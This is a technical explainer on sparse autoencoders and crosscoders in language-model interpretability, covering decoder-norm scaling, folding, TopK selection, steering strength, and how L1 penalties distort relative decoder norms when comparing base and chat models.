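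The release offers target L0 values of 10 and 100 for every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 for four selected layers of each model. Dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million features. Dividing L0 by the number of features gives an average firing frequency of 0.92% for the smallest dictionary at an L0 of 150, and 0.001% for the largest at an L0 of 10. Average firing frequency therefore varies almost a thousandfold within one release, even before accounting for differences between individual features.

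Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in both method and L0. SAELens recommends BatchTopK and JumpReLU and lists plain TopK as legacy, but *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still trains with TopK, at $k = 32$ on Pythia-70M. *AbsTopK* (2025) sets $k$ to about a tenth of the dimension of the model's vectors, which is 51 for Pythia-70M and 256 for Qwen3-4B. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a ready-made JumpReLU autoencoder with a target L0 of 50.

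L1 is now used mainly as a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains L1 autoencoders alongside newer designs on Llama-3.1-8B. It has to try several values of $\lambda$ for L1, but can set JumpReLU's target L0 to match the $k$ of the remaining designs.

At the upper end, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares BatchTopK autoencoders with target L0 values from 400 to 800 and about 16,000 features. At 800, the average feature fires on nearly 5% of tokens. In a *Gemma Scope 2* dictionary of the same width with an L0 of 10, the average is 0.06%. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens would therefore be rarer than average in the first autoencoder but 16 times as frequent as average in the second.

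## Why are decoder norms fixed before features are compared?

Activations have no fixed scale, as the first section noted, because a longer decoder vector can make up for smaller activations. For any positive number $c$,

$$f_i(x)\,d_i = \frac{f_i(x)}{c}\,(c\,d_i).$$

An activation of 6 with a decoder norm of 1 adds a vector of length 6, and so does an activation of 0.6 with a decoder norm of 10. The encoder can produce the smaller activations exactly. If $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $b_i$ its offset, then dividing both by $c$ divides the output by $c$:

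$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{c}\cdot x + \frac{b_i}{c}\right) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i).$$

Every ReLU autoencoder has infinitely many equivalents whose features fire on the same tokens and give the same reconstructions. Each feature's firing frequency and contribution size are identical in all of them, but its mean activation, maximum activation and decoder norm can take any positive value. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this a scale ambiguity. Comparing the mean activations of two features only makes sense after their decoder norms have been fixed.

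### How a longer decoder vector weakens an L1 penalty

The ambiguity also matters during training, because the L1 penalty on activations varies between these equivalent scalings. In the example above, the penalty is $6\lambda$ at norm 1 and $0.6\lambda$ at norm 10, for the same reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the first version of the Gated autoencoder paper, points out that training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by increasing decoder norms and shrinking activations, without making the features sparser.

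The one-feature case from the previous section shows what happens next. Let the concept have strength $s$ and the decoder vector have length $c$, so that an activation $a$ contributes $u = ca$. The loss is

$$(s - ca)^2 + \lambda a = (s-u)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,u.$$

This is the old loss with $\lambda/c$ in place of $\lambda$, so making the decoder vector ten times as long has the same effect as dividing that feature's penalty coefficient by ten. The table uses $\lambda = 1$ and the invented concept from earlier, which is present on 2% of tokens with exponentially distributed strengths.

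| Decoder norm $c$ | Firing threshold, $\lambda/2c$ | Firing frequency | Activation at $s=2$ | Contribution at $s=2$ | Loss at $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.21% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.90% | 0.195 | 1.95 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.99% | 0.020 | 1.995 | 0.020 |

If one feature's decoder norm grows while its coefficient shrinks, shrinkage disappears and the feature fires on nearly every token that contains the concept. But if every feature does this, the penalty can't select short decompositions. The loss also keeps falling as the norm grows, so it has no minimum, and the final norm would depend on how long training ran.

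### Holding every decoder vector at length 1

The older remedy, which predates language models, is to fix the length of each vector. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021), a paper on image models, describes classical sparse coding with a limit of 1 on this length. It gives a different reason for the limit, which is to stop a few vectors with large weights from dominating the reconstruction. An upper limit is enough under an L1 penalty, because lengthening a vector shorter than 1 can always lower the penalty. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues required a length of exactly 1.

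Gradient descent doesn't respect this constraint by itself. A training step with it looks like this:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the decoder vector $d_i$.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that points along the vector, leaving $g_i - (g_i\cdot d_i)\,d_i$.
3. Give the result to the optimizer, which updates the vector.
4. Divide the updated vector by its length.

Suppose $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $g_i = (3, 4)$. Step 2 removes the 3, which would only change the vector's length, and leaves $(0, 4)$. A plain gradient step of size 0.01 then moves the vector to $(1, -0.04)$, which has length 1.0008. Even a step at right angles makes the vector slightly longer, and step 4 corrects this.

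Bricken and colleagues started with step 4 alone, then found that adding step 2 gave what they describe as a small but real reduction in loss. Adam, the usual optimizer, bases each update on running averages of past gradients. Without step 2, those averages include changes in length that step 4 then undoes. Step 4 is still necessary, according to AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, the documentation for a software implementation, because Adam's momentum keeps it from strictly following the corrected gradient.

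Some recent work still fixes decoder norms. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, rescales the decoder vectors to length 1 after every gradient step. It argues that otherwise the scale could be split in any proportion among the encoder, the decoder and the activations, and that its formula for intervening on a feature would not be well defined.

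### Penalising the contribution instead

In notes from April 2024, Conerly and colleagues let the decoder vectors take any length and changed the penalty to

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2.$$

This is $\lambda$ times the sum of the contribution sizes. Growing the decoder vector no longer helps, because the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{f_i(x)}{c}\,\lVert c\,d_i\rVert_2 = f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2.$$

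With one feature, the loss is now $(s-u)^2 + \lambda u$ whatever the decoder norm. The firing threshold and the shrinkage are both $\lambda/2$ again. Conerly and colleagues list shrinkage among the things still to improve.

They call this probably the most important change since their 2023 recipe. They aimed to lower the training loss. With large dictionaries, the 2023 recipe often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. The new recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead without any step to revive them, and it also worked with dictionaries of several million features.

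It isn't clear how much of this comes from the penalty. The new recipe also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero, and Conerly and colleagues say they did not test every decision separately. They add that they worked only on lowering the loss, which is not the ultimate goal.

Free norms don't let a ReLU autoencoder represent anything new, because any solution with free norms has an equivalent with norms of 1, the same reconstruction and the same penalty. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same under both recipes, so if free norms help, they must help the optimizer get closer to that minimum. In *Llama Scope*, a collection of 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture that removing part of each gradient adds noise to Adam's running averages. This doesn't contradict the result of Bricken and colleagues,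 who kept the norm fixed and compared removing that part with leaving it in.

Rescaling a feature doesn't change a penalty on the number of firings. If the feature's encoder row, offset and threshold are all divided by 10, it still fires on the same tokens. Google DeepMind nevertheless held decoder norms at 1 for Gemma Scope, whose JumpReLU autoencoders have such a penalty. Besides making features comparable, fixed norms ensure that the narrow window of pre-activations used to train each threshold covers the same range of contribution sizes for every feature. The window's width is fixed in units of activation, so if one feature had activations a tenth as large as another's and a decoder vector ten times as long, its window would cover a range of contribution sizes ten times as wide.

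### Folding the norms in after training

If decoder norms are left free during training, the activations of different features are on different scales, which can make the autoencoder hard to interpret. Conerly and colleagues therefore rescale the decoder vectors to norm 1 after training and adjust the activations to match, a step known as folding. The norm of feature $i$'s decoder vector before folding is $n_i = \lVert d_i\rVert_2$.

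| Part of feature $i$ | Operation |
|---|---|
| Encoder row | multiply by $n_i$ |
| Encoder offset | multiply by $n_i$ |
| Threshold, if it applies to the encoder reading | multiply by $n_i$ |
| Decoder vector | divide by $n_i$ |

The decoder's constant vector stays as it is. The first two operations multiply the encoder reading by $n_i$. Because $n_i$ is positive, a reading above zero stays above zero, and a reading above its threshold stays above the new threshold. The feature fires on the same tokens as before, with $n_i$ times the activation, and the reconstruction doesn't change:

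$$\big(n_i f_i(x)\big)\,\frac{d_i}{n_i} = f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Feature D in the first section's worked table has the decoder vector (−2.4, 3.2), with a norm of 4, and activations of 2 and 3. After folding, the vector is (−0.6, 0.8) and the activations are 8 and 12. On token 3, the feature still adds (−4.8, 6.4).

The 2024 recipe used a plain ReLU, so the equations in the notes have no threshold. By the same algebra, a feature's threshold must also be multiplied by its decoder norm, or the conversion will change which features fire. D has a norm of 4, so a threshold of 1.5 should become 6. If it stayed at 1.5, D would fire on any value that was above 0.375 before the conversion. C has a norm of only 0.5, so an unchanged threshold would make it fire too rarely. A threshold of 8 should become 4, and if it stayed at 8, C's activation of 10, which becomes 5, would no longer pass.

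Folding the decoder norm into the activation makes each activation equal to the size of the feature's contribution, which can reverse the order of features ranked by mean activation. Feature C's mean activation when active is four times feature D's before folding and half of D's afterwards.

Rescaling the input, described in the previous section, can't change the order of the activations in a dictionary because it multiplies them all by the same number, whereas folding multiplies each feature's activations by a different number.

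### Why folding can break a TopK autoencoder

A ReLU or a learned threshold compares each feature with a value of its own, but TopK compares features with each other. Take two features on one token:

| | Activation | Decoder norm | Contribution size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Feature B | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With $k = 1$, TopK keeps A because its activation of 5 is larger than B's 2. Folding the decoder norms into the activations changes them to 1 and 6, so TopK keeps B instead. This changes both the reconstruction and which tokens each feature fires on.

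In this case, the change might be an improvement. If the two decoder vectors are perpendicular and the readings are accurate, dropping A instead of B reduces the squared error from 36 to 1. But training adapted the encoder and decoder to the original selection, so the new one may not be better across a whole text. Either way, statistics from before the conversion no longer describe the autoencoder.

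Folding preserves the order of the activations if all the norms are equal, because it multiplies every activation by the same number. Holding the norms at 1 throughout training keeps them equal. *Llama Scope* (He et al.) instead leaves the norms free and ranks features by activation times decoder norm. In the example, this selects B both before and after folding.

The team's software library applies the same idea more widely. OpenMOSS's *Models*, the library's documentation, describes a setting, on by default, that multiplies each encoder reading by the decoder norm, applies the activation function and then divides by the norm. This makes no difference to a ReLU, but it changes which features TopK selects and what a JumpReLU threshold means. The threshold then applies to contribution sizes, which folding doesn't alter, so it must stay the same, even though the table of operations above multiplies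 it by the norm.

BatchTopK has the same weakness during training. SAELens saves these autoencoders as JumpReLU ones after a fixed threshold has replaced the ranking. Folding is then possible even with unequal norms, as long as each feature gets its own threshold. If the common threshold is 3, A passes with an activation of 5 and B fails with 2. Folding changes the activations to 1 for A and 6 for B, and the thresholds to 0.6 and 9, so A still passes and B still fails. Keeping the threshold at 3 for both would stop A from firing and make B fire.

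### Which public dictionaries have norms of 1?

The decoder vectors in *Llama Scope* should all have length 1, because the paper describes folding as part of the processing after training. He and colleagues did not fix the norms during training. The starting norm depended on the size of the dictionary, and was 0.5 for the autoencoders with about 32,000 features and 0.25 for those with about 128,000.

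In *Norms of decoder weights*, a discussion on Hugging Face, sjgerstner measured the decoder norms of Gemma Scope's transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a component's output from its input. The norms were all within 0.00000024 of 1. Google replied that training had renormalised the vectors after every update and that the differences came from rounding. It justified the constraint by the risk that training could otherwise shrink activations to lower the penalty. This reason fits an L1 penalty, which grows with activation size, better than a penalty that counts firings.

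Research dictionaries often follow the same convention. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained five types of autoencoder, from L1 to JumpReLU, and normalised the decoder vectors after training. They tested whether a feature reappears in another training run by comparing only the vectors' directions, which doesn't depend on the norms. The common norm matters for their other comparison, between the mean activations of features that do and don't reappear.

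All of these examples have equal norms. Unequal norms are a greater risk in dictionaries that people train themselves, because converting the norms to 1 can be a separate step. OpenMOSS, for example, lists a separate function for it. The check that sjgerstner used takes one line of code, but it has to measure lengths along the right axis. Papers usually write decoder vectors as columns, while these files store them as rows, so the lengths of the columns in these files aren't decoder norms.

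### What unequal norms do to steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the model's activation vector. With a coefficient $\alpha$, the added vector has length $\alpha\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$. At $\alpha = 10$, steering with feature A from the TopK example adds a vector of length 2, while steering with feature B adds one of length 30. An experimenter who used the same coefficient for both could conclude that B has far more influence on the model, when the main difference is that B's added vector was 15 times as long.

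Such a difference is large compared with the range of steering strengths that work. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a steering experiment, found that the best strength was around half the typical size of a layer's activations and that only a narrow range of values was acceptable. If the typical length is 20, the target is about 10. With a coefficient of 10, the vector added for A is then a fifth of the target length, and the one added for B is longer than the model's own vector. If both norms are 1, the same coefficient gives both additions the right length, though their effects may still differ.

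Even after folding, coefficients are not comparable between layers or models, because a change of length 10 is large where activation vectors have length 20 and small where they have length 500. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a coefficient of 1 may not be an equal intervention in two dictionaries, and ask researchers to report how they convert intervention strength into the model's own units.

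Some interventions have the same effect however the decoder is scaled. Ablation, as Bricken and colleagues define it, subtracts a feature's activation times its decoder vector, and rescaling does not change this product. Setting a feature to a multiple of its own maximum activation also works, because the maximum shrinks by the same factor as the decoder norm grows. If a feature is instead set to a fixed number such as 10, the size of the intervention depends on the decoder norm.

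### What a decoder norm can still tell

Once every decoder norm is 1, the norm contains no information about a feature's quality, because a feature that has never fired has the same norm as one that captures a concept perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features during training, they gave them new decoder vectors of length 1 before the features had learned anything. Any information in the original norm is now part of the activations.

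A free norm does vary between features, but part of the variation comes from the way training was set up. Under the norm-weighted penalty, rescaling a feature has no effect on the loss, so the loss doesn't favor any particular norm. This has a precise consequence. If the loss stays the same when $d_i$ grows and $w_i$ and $b_i$ shrink in proportion, then

$$d_i\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = w_i\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} + b_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i}.$$

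Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the left side determines how fast $\lVert d_i\rVert^2$ changes, and the right side determines how fast $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i^2$ changes. These quantities change at the same rate, so their difference keeps its initial value throughout training.

Two training runs can learn the same feature, with the same direction and the same contribution on every token, but end with different decoder norms. Suppose the decoder norm times the encoder length, $\sqrt{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i^2}$, ends at 4 in both runs, and training preserves the difference between the two squared lengths. If the lengths start equal, both end at 2. If the squared decoder norm starts 6 above the squared encoder length, the decoder norm ends at about 2.8 and the encoder length at about 1.4. Adam doesn't preserve this difference exactly, but it doesn't push the decoder norm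 toward a particular value either. Conerly and colleagues started their decoder norms somewhere between 0.05 and 1, and say they chose the value in an unprincipled way.

Weight penalties can also change the decoder norm. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalizes the size of the encoder and decoder weights. If a feature has an encoder row of length 4 and a decoder norm of 1, the squared lengths add up to 17. Rescaling both to 2 lowers the sum to 8, so a squared penalty favors the version with a decoder norm of 2 if the rest of the loss doesn't depend on the scale. The paper notes that fixing decoder norms at 1 cancels this effect on the decoder, because the sum of the squared decoder weights is then constant.

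A large unconstrained decoder norm may reflect a large contribution, a particular starting value or a weight penalty, and we can't tell which from the norm alone. Multiplying the norm by the feature's mean activation when active gives the mean size of its contribution, which doesn't depend on how the feature is scaled. Rescaling also leaves the ratio of two decoder norms unchanged if both vectors share one activation, as when a single dictionary spans two models, because it multiplies both vectors by the same number.

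## What do decoder norms mean when one dictionary spans two models?

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that has one set of features for two or more models, or for several layers of one model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, partly to find out what fine-tuning changes inside a language model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. For example, it can turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model.

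Both models read the same text. On each token, the crosscoder takes one activation vector from each model and computes a single activation per feature:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i^{\text{base}}\cdot x^{\text{base}} + w_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_i\big).$$

Each feature has one activation, $f_i$, and two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$. It adds $f_i\,d_i^{\text{base}}$ to the reconstruction of the base model's vector and $f_i\,d_i^{\text{chat}}$ to the reconstruction of the chat model's vector. Because the activation is the same in both, the ratio of the two decoder norms equals the ratio of the two contribution sizes on every token. A single decoder norm can't be interpreted this way, because it depends on how the feature is scaled.

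### The relative decoder norm

Researchers usually report the ratio as a number between 0 and 1, called the relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2}.$$

The feature contributes equally to both models at 0.5, only to the chat model at 1, and only to the base model at 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three obvious groups by relative decoder norm, which the researchers interpreted as features specific to the base model, specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, which may reflect what fine-tuning removed or added, but most of them had no readily apparent meaning.

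A relative norm of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the two models represent a concept in the same way, because norms don't measure direction. For almost all the shared features, the two decoder vectors were closely aligned, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

The ratio depends on the scale of the two models' activation vectors. If the chat model's vectors are all 1.5 times as long, a concept that both models represent identically gets a relative norm of 0.6, unless someone rescales the vectors first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, saw a shift of this kind with Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version has longer activation vectors than its base version.

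### How an L1 penalty makes a shared concept look exclusive

The original crosscoder loss adds the squared reconstruction errors of the two models to an L1 penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\big).$$

Take a concept that both models represent in the same direction, with a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. Hold the feature's activation at 1 and set $\lambda = 1$. If $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the two decoder norms, the loss is

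$$(0.4 - n_b)^2 + n_b \;+\; (2 - n_c)^2 + n_c.$$

Each half is the one-feature L1 problem from the second section, where the solution is the true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The fitted norms are therefore 0 and 1.5, which gives a relative norm of 1. The true strengths would give 2/2.4, or about 0.83.

A concept can also look exclusive to the chat model when its strengths in the two models are less unequal. If its strength is 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, the fitted norms are 0 and 0.5. On real text, where activations vary, the base norm is zero whenever the concept's average strength in the base model, weighted by the feature's activation, is at most $\lambda/2$ (with the other features held fixed). This condition doesn't depend on the concept's strength in the chat model.

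Much of this comes from adding the two norms. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined end to end, $\sqrt{n_b^2+n_c^2}$, true norms of 0.4 and 2 would be fitted as about 0.30 and 1.51, which preserves their ratio of 1 to 5. Lindsey and colleagues say that this version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, but they recommend the sum for finding features specific to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the joint length produces no exclusive features at all. The three groups are therefore at least partly a product of the penalty.

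Minder and colleagues call this error Complete Shrinkage. They also describe one that can occur without any shrinkage, Latent Decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose both models represent a concept by the same vector of length 1, but not always on the same tokens. A crosscoder could use three features, one shared and one exclusive to each model, or make do with only the two exclusive ones:

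| Token | Strength in base | Strength in chat | Firing, three features | Firing, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | shared | base-only, chat-only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | chat-only | chat-only |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | base-only | base-only |
| **Total firings** | | | 3 | 4 |
| **Total L1 penalty** | | | $4\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |

Both solutions give the same reconstructions. The L1 penalty is also the same, because the shared feature adds $2\lambda$ each time it fires, as much as the two exclusive features add by firing once each. Learning the shared feature therefore doesn't lower the loss, and leaving it out frees a place in the dictionary. The chat-only feature then has a relative norm of 1, even though the base model also represents the concept on half the tokens where the feature fires.

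### A test on the activation vectors

To check whether a chat-only feature is really absent from the base model, one has to go back to the activation vectors. Minder and colleagues do this with a test they call Latent Scaling. For a target vector $y_t$ on each token, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's chat contribution that fits the targets best:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f_i(x_t)\,d_i^{\text{chat}} - y_t\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,(d_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_t)}{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2\,\sum_t f_i(x_t)^2}.$$

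They calculate $\beta$ separately for targets from the base model and the chat model, then divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature explains nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

The choice of target separates the two errors. For Complete Shrinkage, the target is what the other features fail to reconstruct. In the example with strengths of 0.4 and 2, the best multiples are 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 and 2/1.5 = 1.33. Their ratio, called the error ratio, is 0.2, which matches the true ratio of the strengths even though the base norm is zero. For Latent Decoupling, the target is the reconstruction, because it already includes the concept supplied by other features. The chat-only feature in the table has a reconstruction ratio of 0.5.

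Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, and both hypothetical features narrowly fail this test.

They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and the other with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. They called a feature chat-only if its base decoder norm was at most a fifth of its chat norm, which means a relative norm of at least 0.83. By this rule, the concept with strengths of 0.4 and 2 would count as chat-only even without shrinkage, but the one with 0.5 and 1 would not. They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. The table gives the number of features that looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model and how many were false by a lenient standard, a scaling ratio above 0.6.

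| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
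| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive features were false in four of the five pairs, and just under half in the other. BatchTopK had a much smaller share of false ones in the first three pairs. It found no exclusive features in the last two, so the lack of false ones there is weak evidence in its favor.

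An L1 crosscoder that another group trained on the same Gemma models had similar problems. It had 265 chat-only features out of 16,384, and 17.7% of them had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% range of the shared features. Their error ratios were higher than in the original experiment, which suggests more Complete Shrinkage.

### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK has no penalty that pushes decoder norms towards zero, which removes the main cause of Complete Shrinkage. It also limits the number of firings, which favours the shared feature in the three-token example, because that solution needs three firings rather than four. Minder and colleagues rank features by contribution size, as He and colleagues did for *Llama Scope*, but they use the sum of the two decoder norms instead of a single norm.

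They also tested whether the norm ratio identifies features that matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of a set of features to the base model's activation vector, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. For each crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms into an upper and a lower half. With BatchTopK, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap on nine early tokens of the response, while adding the lower half closed only 6%. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse.

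The L1 crosscoder had still learned useful features. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens, about the same as with BatchTopK. Ranking its chat-only features by Latent Scaling also found the important ones, which ranking by the norm ratio had failed to do.

The usual decoder-norm cut-off also misses some features under BatchTopK. In the Gemma comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had scaling ratios below 0.2, against 13 with L1. Only 134 BatchTopK features met the norm criterion, so at least 167 passed the stricter scaling-ratio test without being labelled chat-only.

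### The opposite error: missing exclusive features

A crosscoder has limited capacity, and a shared feature can reduce the error in two models at once. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK would select it over an exclusive feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they tried selecting features separately for each model, the additional chat-only features showed more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

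Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the same competition also affects which exclusive features an L1 crosscoder learns. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. In synthetic data with 450 true concepts, a crosscoder with 4,096 features showed no such difference. With 700 concepts and 1,024 features, the exclusive features again fired more often. They propose that when a dictionary has too few features, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it covers several concepts. To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the penalty on those features to 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The exclusive features then fired less often, and most became interpretable.

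In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two models with different architectures, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They report that a standard crosscoder, in this case one using BatchTopK, practically never produces a decoder norm of exactly zero. Even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had a mean relative norm of 0.89, so their Qwen decoder vectors were roughly an eighth as long as their Llama ones.

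Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, assigns some features to each model before training and fixes the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. On synthetic data it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but generally with more false positives. They accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an unnecessary one.

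The relative norm of a dedicated feature is 0 or 1 by construction, so it can't be evidence that the feature's concept is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer each feature's decoder vector to the other model, and had a language model judge whether steering with the vector had the same effect in both models. Dedicated features got the highest exclusivity score more often than features selected by their norms in a standard crosscoder.

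*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares the geometry of features in a standard crosscoder and a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. In the standard crosscoder, which has 8,192 features, it labels the 819 with the highest norm ratios as exclusive to one model and the 819 with the lowest as exclusive to the other. Only 15.8% of the nearest neighbours of features labelled exclusive to one model had the same label, compared with about 10% expected from random labels. In the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, 98.4% did. Features with extreme norm ratios in the standard crosscoder evidently don't form a separate group. The 98.4% figure is weak support for the dedicated labels, though, because fixing one decoder vector at zero may be enough to separate the groups.

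Newer work still uses the ratio, often to shortlist features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model on a few false facts. The resulting changes are small and rare, so they add little to the reconstruction error, and existing crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, tend to miss them. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activation vectors, and only non-shared features can reduce this loss. Kassem and colleagues then take the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms and steer with each one to see whether the trained behaviour appears or disappears. In ten fine-tuned models, this reliably found features that controlled the behaviour.

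The labels "exclusive" and "shared" may not be comparable across papers, or even across runs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits its cut-offs separately to each crosscoder, so two features with the same norm ratio could get different labels in different runs.

### Norms across layers

A crosscoder can also span several layers of one model, with a decoder vector for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all 18 layers of a model. Most features' decoder norms peaked at one layer and decreased on both sides, often so gradually that the norm was substantial in most layers.

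Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) show in *fmxcoders* that a feature's decoder norms can be spread across many more layers than its activation depends on. For each feature, they divide the sum of its decoder norms by the largest one. With eight layers, this ratio is 8 if the norms are equal and 1 if only one layer has a non-zero norm. Standard crosscoders averaged more than 7. They then set the input from each layer to zero in turn, measured how much the feature's activation changed, and calculated the same ratio for these changes. It was about 2, so a typical feature depended on about two layers.

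Both results can be true because decoder norms describe what a feature adds to the reconstructions, while the encoder determines when it fires. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a feature that reads from one layer can help reconstruct all eight. Similarly, in a dictionary that spans two models, a feature with equal decoder norms might fire almost entirely in response to one of them. Demou and colleagues reduced the problem across layers by hiding random layers from the encoder during training and by building each feature's weights in different layers from a common set of components. Together, these changes roughly doubled the number of layers on which a feature depended.

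## What does it mean when a feature fires very rarely or very often?

Firing frequencies within one autoencoder can differ by several orders of magnitude, so researchers usually plot them as a histogram with the base-10 logarithm of the frequency on the horizontal axis. A value of −5 means that a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and the height of each bar is the number of features in that range.

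The height of each bar in the histogram of log10 firing frequency is the number of features in that range, not how often they fire in total. One feature at −1 fires as often as 10,000 features at −5 combined, so the tallest bars may account for very little of L0. Features that never fire are also awkward to plot, because zero has no logarithm. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) places them in a separate spike at −6.5, which a reader could mistake for a real frequency of about 3 in 10 million.

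### The ultralow-frequency cluster

Bricken and colleagues used these histograms to compare training runs by how many features each had recovered and how rare the rarest were. They assumed that rare concepts are harder to learn because the training data contains few examples of them.

Many of Bricken and colleagues' histograms of feature firing frequency had two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. Almost all features around the upper peak seemed interpretable, and almost none around the lower one did, although they describe this as anecdotal. They named the lower group the ultralow density cluster. In dictionaries with many features and a strong L1 penalty, the two groups overlapped in frequency, but they could be separated by also using the encoder offset and the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder vector.

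Nanda found a much larger cluster of rarely firing features when he trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on another one-layer model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% ultralow-density and 4% dead features in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. These rare features contributed almost nothing, since without them the autoencoder still preserved 91% of the layer's effect on the language model's loss, down from 92%.

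Oddly, these features had nearly the same encoder row. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average row was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder vectors did not share a direction. A second run with a different random seed produced the same encoder direction. Nanda took this as evidence that the direction was a real property of the language model.

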